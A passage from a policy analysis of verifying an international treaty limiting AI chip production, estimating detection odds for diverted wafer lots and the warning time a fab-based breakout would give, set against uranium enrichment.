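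$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

The table uses the IAEA's high level of 90 percent for *p*. It assumes that inspectors pick newly started lots at random and can recognize an accelerator from one wafer.

| Share of lots diverted | Accelerator dies a year | Lots to check | Time at two lots a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870,000 to 1.5 million | 22 | 11 days |
| 1% | 87,000 to 150,000 | 230 | about 4 months |
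| 0.1% | 8,700 to 15,000 | 2,300 | about 3 years |

Inspectors who checked two lots a day would probably find a 1 percent diversion by the time the first diverted wafers left the fab. They would probably miss a 0.1 percent diversion for years, although a diversion that small would also take years to produce a large number of accelerators. An automatic camera that checked every lot would find either diversion within weeks.

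The violator's best chance would be to keep its lots out of the sample, either by hiding them in storage during a visit or by sending them around the camera. Random checks therefore work only if inspectors know how many lots there are.

### Uncertain counts

Wafers are easier to count than uranium gas because each one is a separate object. Every blank wafer that enters the fab either stays inside or leaves as a finished wafer or scrap. Baker describes several ways to check the operator's figures. Instruments on the machines or their power supplies could record how much the fab processes, and inspectors could monitor its material purchases and watch its gates for undeclared shipments. To hide a batch of wafers, an operator would have to make all of this evidence match the declared figures.

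Scrap would be harder to check. Fabs discard faulty wafers and dies, and an operator could record good ones as faulty. Similarly, the IAEA lists overstating how much nuclear material a plant has discarded as one way a country might conceal a diversion.

Underreporting yield would be especially tempting under a quota, when the fab makes some accelerators legally. Suppose it gets 50 usable dies from each wafer but reports 45. It would gain 5,000 hidden dies for every 1,000 wafers, and inspectors would have no obvious reason to doubt the lower yield. To catch this, they would have to count the rejected dies, test some of them and watch the fab destroy them all. If they started at the packaging plant, they would miss the hidden dies.

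Estimates made without inspectors' access are much less precise. Estimates of how many Ascend dies Huawei obtained from TSMC range from just over 2 million to more than 2.9 million, even though one company made them all. An error that large could hide a year of covert production.

### Undeclared plants

Even perfect counts at declared fabs would miss production elsewhere. To find a hidden room inside a declared fab, Baker suggests comparing the building with its design, as the IAEA does, and looking for undeclared machines. To find a secret fab, Baker suggests using satellites to look for construction, tracking equipment makers' sales and sending inspectors to suspicious sites.

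The IAEA's experience suggests that intelligence agencies would have to do much of this work. The IAEA has investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures were the first to reveal a secret facility.

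A secret fab should be much easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, which can be small. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and Scher and Thiergart think that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult. Inspectors would also have to track older optical scanners, because SMIC has made accelerators without EUV.

A secret mask shop or packaging plant is more plausible than a secret fab because it needs far fewer machines. But the masks would have to enter a declared fab and the finished wafers would have to leave it, so inspectors at the gates could intercept both.

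## Warning time in covert and open breakout

Detecting a breakout helps only if other governments still have time to stop it. Warning time measures how long they have:

$$\text{warning time} = T(Q) - t$$

The breakout time, *T*(*Q*), runs from the decision to switch until the violator has produced the quantity *Q*. The detection time, *t*, runs from the same decision until other governments find out. In an open breakout, they find out at once, so the warning time equals the breakout time. In a covert breakout, the violator may finish before they find out, which leaves no warning.

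### How many accelerators matter

For enriched uranium, *Q* is usually one significant quantity, though *3. Uranium*, a chapter of an assessment of the 2015 Iran deal, calls even this amount "somewhat arbitrary".

Accelerators have no agreed equivalent. In January 2025, the US government set a number for a related purpose in an export rule that it later withdrew. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) reports that each country in the rule's middle tier could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if it aligned its chip controls with American ones. Vetted US cloud companies could install more there. US officials were apparently willing to accept tens of thousands of accelerators in a country they didn't fully trust, but we can't infer from this how many they would have considered dangerous.

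A better starting point is the training run that a treaty would forbid. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals, one with a limit of 10²⁴ operations, one with 10²⁵ and two with 10²⁷. At Scher and colleagues' rate, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is 32 accelerator-years. The table scales this up, assuming that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

| Limit, in operations | Time with 10,000 H100s | Time with 100,000 | Time with 1 million | Fastest number for one large fab |
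|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 28 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes | 20,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours | 62,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 3.2 years | 4 months | 12 days | 620,000 |

The last column reflects a trade-off, because more accelerators shorten the training run but take longer to make. Leaving out installation, the time from the decision to a trained model is

$$T = D + \frac{Q}{R} + \frac{k}{Q}$$

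where *D* is the fixed delay, *R* is the production rate and *k* is the number of accelerator-years the run needs. The total is shortest when making the accelerators takes as long as using them, which happens at

$$Q = \sqrt{kR}$$

A fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month and gets 40 usable H100-sized dies from each could supply 12 million accelerators a year. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the best number is then

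$$\sqrt{32{,}000 \times 12{,}000{,}000} \approx 620{,}000$$

and production and training each take a little under three weeks. A violator in a hurry could do slightly better by starting the run on its first accelerators and adding the rest as they arrived.

Nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, so none of these numbers can serve as a threshold the way 25 kilograms does for uranium. For calculating warning time, 100,000 accelerators is a reasonable middle value.

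### Warning time from each starting point

The chip rows below assume the same large fab, with enough HBM and packaging for its output. In an open breakout, the government switches the whole fab at once. In a covert one, it uses 1 percent of the lots to make about 10,000 accelerators a month, while inspectors check two newly started lots a day. The inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding a forbidden lot within 16 weeks of the first one. Once they do, secrecy no longer helps, so the government switches the whole fab. If the government has banked dies instead, it does the covert work at a packaging plant, where visiting inspectors discover it after four weeks.

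The uranium rows assume a declared plant with the same capacity as Iran Watch's hypothetical secret one. It makes one significant quantity after 12 days of set-up. Inspectors come every four weeks, and the operator starts just after they leave.

| Starting point | Open: warning | Covert: time to detection | Covert: time to the quantity | Covert: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators, new design | 71 weeks | 60 weeks | 88 weeks | 28 weeks |
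| 100,000 accelerators, design but no masks | 32 weeks | 21 weeks | 49 weeks | 28 weeks |
| 100,000 accelerators, masks ready | 28 weeks | 16 weeks | 44 weeks | 28 weeks |
| 100,000 accelerators, tested dies banked | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Natural uranium | 21 weeks | 4 weeks | 21 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | none |

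The 71 weeks in the top row are unrealistic, because a government is unlikely to announce its breakout before it has a chip design. It could have the chip designed in secret and expel the inspectors only when the masks were ready, which would leave 28 weeks of warning. The top three rows have the same covert warning time because inspectors who look only at wafers can't detect chip design or mask making.

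A government that left the MIRI treaty by the rules would give far more warning. Its twelve months' notice plus 28 weeks comes to about 80 weeks, as long as it started no accelerator wafers before the notice ran out.

Secrecy gains the violator very little when the goal is 100,000 accelerators. By the time inspectors find the diversion in week 16, the fab has started enough forbidden lots for about 38,000. The other 62,000 still have to go through the whole process, just as in an open breakout.

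It gains much more at 10,000 accelerators, which need only ten lots. Inspectors who check two lots a day see about 6 percent of the 1,000 lots that the fab starts each month. The chance that all ten forbidden lots escape is

$$0.94^{10} \approx 54\%$$

and the violator could then stop. For the hundred lots needed to make 100,000 accelerators, the chance is only 0.2 percent. Spreading the lots over several years wouldn't help the violator, because its chance of escaping depends on how many forbidden lots it starts and not on how fast it starts them. So random checks of this kind protect well against a large covert program but poorly against a small one.

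### From no accelerators to very many

At full output, the fab in the table would make its first 100,000 accelerators in three days and its first million in a month. In practice, the start would be slower because some lots move through the fab faster than others and the packaging plant would need time to reach full speed. The fab could still go from no accelerators to hundreds of thousands within weeks.

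The choice of *Q* therefore matters little in an open breakout by a large fab. With masks ready, the warning time is 28 weeks for 10,000 accelerators, 28 for 100,000 and 32 for 1 million. Quantity matters much more in uranium enrichment, where a plant starting from uranium enriched to 5 percent would need 8 weeks for one significant quantity and 32 for five.

The long delay can also mislead governments that judge a program by its output. An enrichment plant's stock grows week by week, so other governments can see the danger increasing and perhaps negotiate a stop when the violator has half the material it needs. A fab has no finished accelerators after 20 weeks but may have a million 12 weeks later, so governments would have to act on evidence of unfinished wafers.

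A million H100s a month is an upper limit. An H100 takes up about half as much packaging space as a Rubin, so this output would use roughly 40 percent of the CoWoS packaging capacity that TSMC should have at the end of 2026. It would also use more than a fifth of that year's HBM. If a cap left only a tenth of the packaging capacity, output would fall to about 260,000 a month. The first 100,000 H100s would then take 29 weeks, a week longer than at the full rate, and the first million would take 44 weeks.

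### Installing and using the accelerators

Accelerators cannot be used until technicians have mounted them in servers, connected them and supplied power and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centers could supply. At that rate, 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts and a million would need about 1,200, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

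A violator could have a data center building ready by the time the accelerators arrived. Elon Musk's company xAI says that in 2024 it turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 Nvidia accelerators in 122 days, which is less time than wafers spend in the fab and packaging plant. Once the accelerators arrived, assembling and testing the servers might add four to eight weeks.

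If installation takes six weeks, a violator with masks ready would have 100,000 working accelerators after about 34 weeks. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take another 17 weeks, for a total of 51. With 620,000 accelerators, the total would be about 39 weeks. A government that only wanted to run more copies of a model it already had could start as soon as the first servers worked.

Installation gives other governments another chance to detect a covert program. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites and other methods can find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless someone is hiding them. A concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Below 10,000, detection quickly gets harder. A site with 1,000 needs only the sort of cooling equipment found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

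A violator could spread 100,000 accelerators over a hundred small sites. The connections between sites would be much slower than those inside a data center, so training would take longer. Copies of a finished model can run separately, so spreading them out would slow them down much less.

### Accelerators a government already owns

Seizing existing chips may be faster for a violator than making new ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, so the total would be roughly 2 million. Making another 100,000 would add only 5 percent. If the Chinese government seized all 2 million and could link them efficiently, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about six days.

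For a country like that, the fab's 28 weeks offer little protection while the existing accelerators still work. The MIRI draft allows for ways to switch them off remotely, and Scher and colleagues note that concentrating them in a few monitored facilities would also make them easier for other governments to disable. If the accelerators were disabled, the violator would need its fab to replace them. Fab breakout also matters for countries that have advanced fabs but few accelerators.

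Hidden accelerators are harder to deal with. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a plan for joint control of AI by the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, so the 1.5 percent not found would be about 300,000 chips. A covert program using 1 percent of a fab's lots would need two and a half years to make that many.

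A government planning to cheat would therefore do better to hide accelerators before the treaty than to make them secretly afterward. But Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years. Under a strict ban on new production, the hidden and monitored stocks would both shrink, and fabs would gradually become the main way to get a large number of working accelerators.

Plan A expresses little concern about the hidden 1.5 percent, because it estimates that a secret project with that much hardware would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate depends on assumptions about AI progress as well as the number of chips, and it assumes that the two countries keep developing AI together, as the plan proposes. So it shouldn't be applied directly to a treaty that stops development.

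### How much warning governments need

Other governments need time to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. Scher and colleagues propose that they start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means if those fail. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but not the response.

The formal route can take longer than 28 weeks. After Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, the agency's board took 14 months to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Export bans can work faster. If the violator had no HBM in stock, the few countries that make it could stop deliveries within days, leaving the fab with dies that nobody could turn into normal accelerators. Sabotage or air strikes could also be quick, but they might start a war.

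The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted a breakout time of a year. *3. Uranium* predicted that the deal would provide this for the first decade, after which better centrifuges would gradually shorten it. But the one-year figure depended on the favorable assumption that Iran would reinstall only its oldest type of centrifuge, in which case Albright and Burkhard calculate a breakout time of 12.4 months. They calculate seven or eight months if Iran also reinstalled about 1,000 better centrifuges that the deal had put into storage.

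By this standard, 28 weeks of warning is a little over half of what the negotiators wanted, though much longer than the two to three months before the deal. Including installation and a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the total is between nine months and a year. Stored dies are the chip equivalent of Iran's stored centrifuges but have a larger effect, cutting the warning from 28 weeks to 8.

One proposal from September 2026, modeled on the Iran deal, would keep the AI models that a treaty permits two to three years away from models that could improve themselves without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The margin is wide because AI progress is hard to predict and each new model helps to build the next. If an estimate of three years turned out to be one, slow institutions would still have time to react. Chip production would take up only part of that time. Under the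 proposal, negotiators could trade limits on models against limits on chips, for instance by permitting a stronger model but only half as many chips.

No fab ready to make accelerators could provide two years of warning by itself. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain. They decided against dismantling them because they think monitoring can work and want to keep the benefits of existing AI.

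A violator may also be unsure how long its own breakout would take. *3. Uranium* argues that Iran couldn't be confident of its breakout time because it had never made weapon-grade uranium. A country with an untested accelerator design would have similar doubts. A country whose fab had made the same accelerator before the cap would have far fewer.

### How much each assumption matters

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting point is 28 weeks of warning for 100,000 accelerators with masks ready.

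| Changed assumption | Warning time |
|---|---|
| Fab starts a tenth as many wafers | 32 weeks |
| Only a tenth of packaging capacity still operates | 29 weeks |
| Fab runs below capacity to avoid queues | 20 weeks |
| Untried design needs a correction like Blackwell's | about 41 weeks |
| Packaging plants have closed | 48 to 61 weeks |
| Violator has 100,000 tested dies in store | 8 weeks |
| No inspectors in the fab, which switches completely in secret | about 5 weeks |

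The size of the fab makes little difference to warning time, because nearly all of the 28 weeks are fixed delay. Limiting the number of fabs would therefore add much less warning time than destroying stored dies or closing packaging plants.

Inspections make the largest difference to warning time. Without them, the first public sign of a complete switch might be a shortage of phone chips, about five weeks before the accelerators were ready. Inspectors checking two lots a day would detect the switch on the first day.

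The table measures the time until other governments find out, but they may doubt the evidence. If they spent eight weeks arguing over whether some large dies were meant for accelerators or for permitted network switches, the 28 weeks would shrink to 20. A treaty could save some of this time by requiring the fab to stop any disputed lot until inspectors had identified it.

The number of accelerators a violator needs could also fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. After five years at that pace, 400 accelerators could do what now takes 100,000. The fixed delay would stay the same, but 400 accelerators fit on about ten wafers, less than half of one lot. Inspectors who checked 6 percent of lots would almost certainly miss that lot. The MIRI draft restricts research on such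 algorithms partly for this reason.
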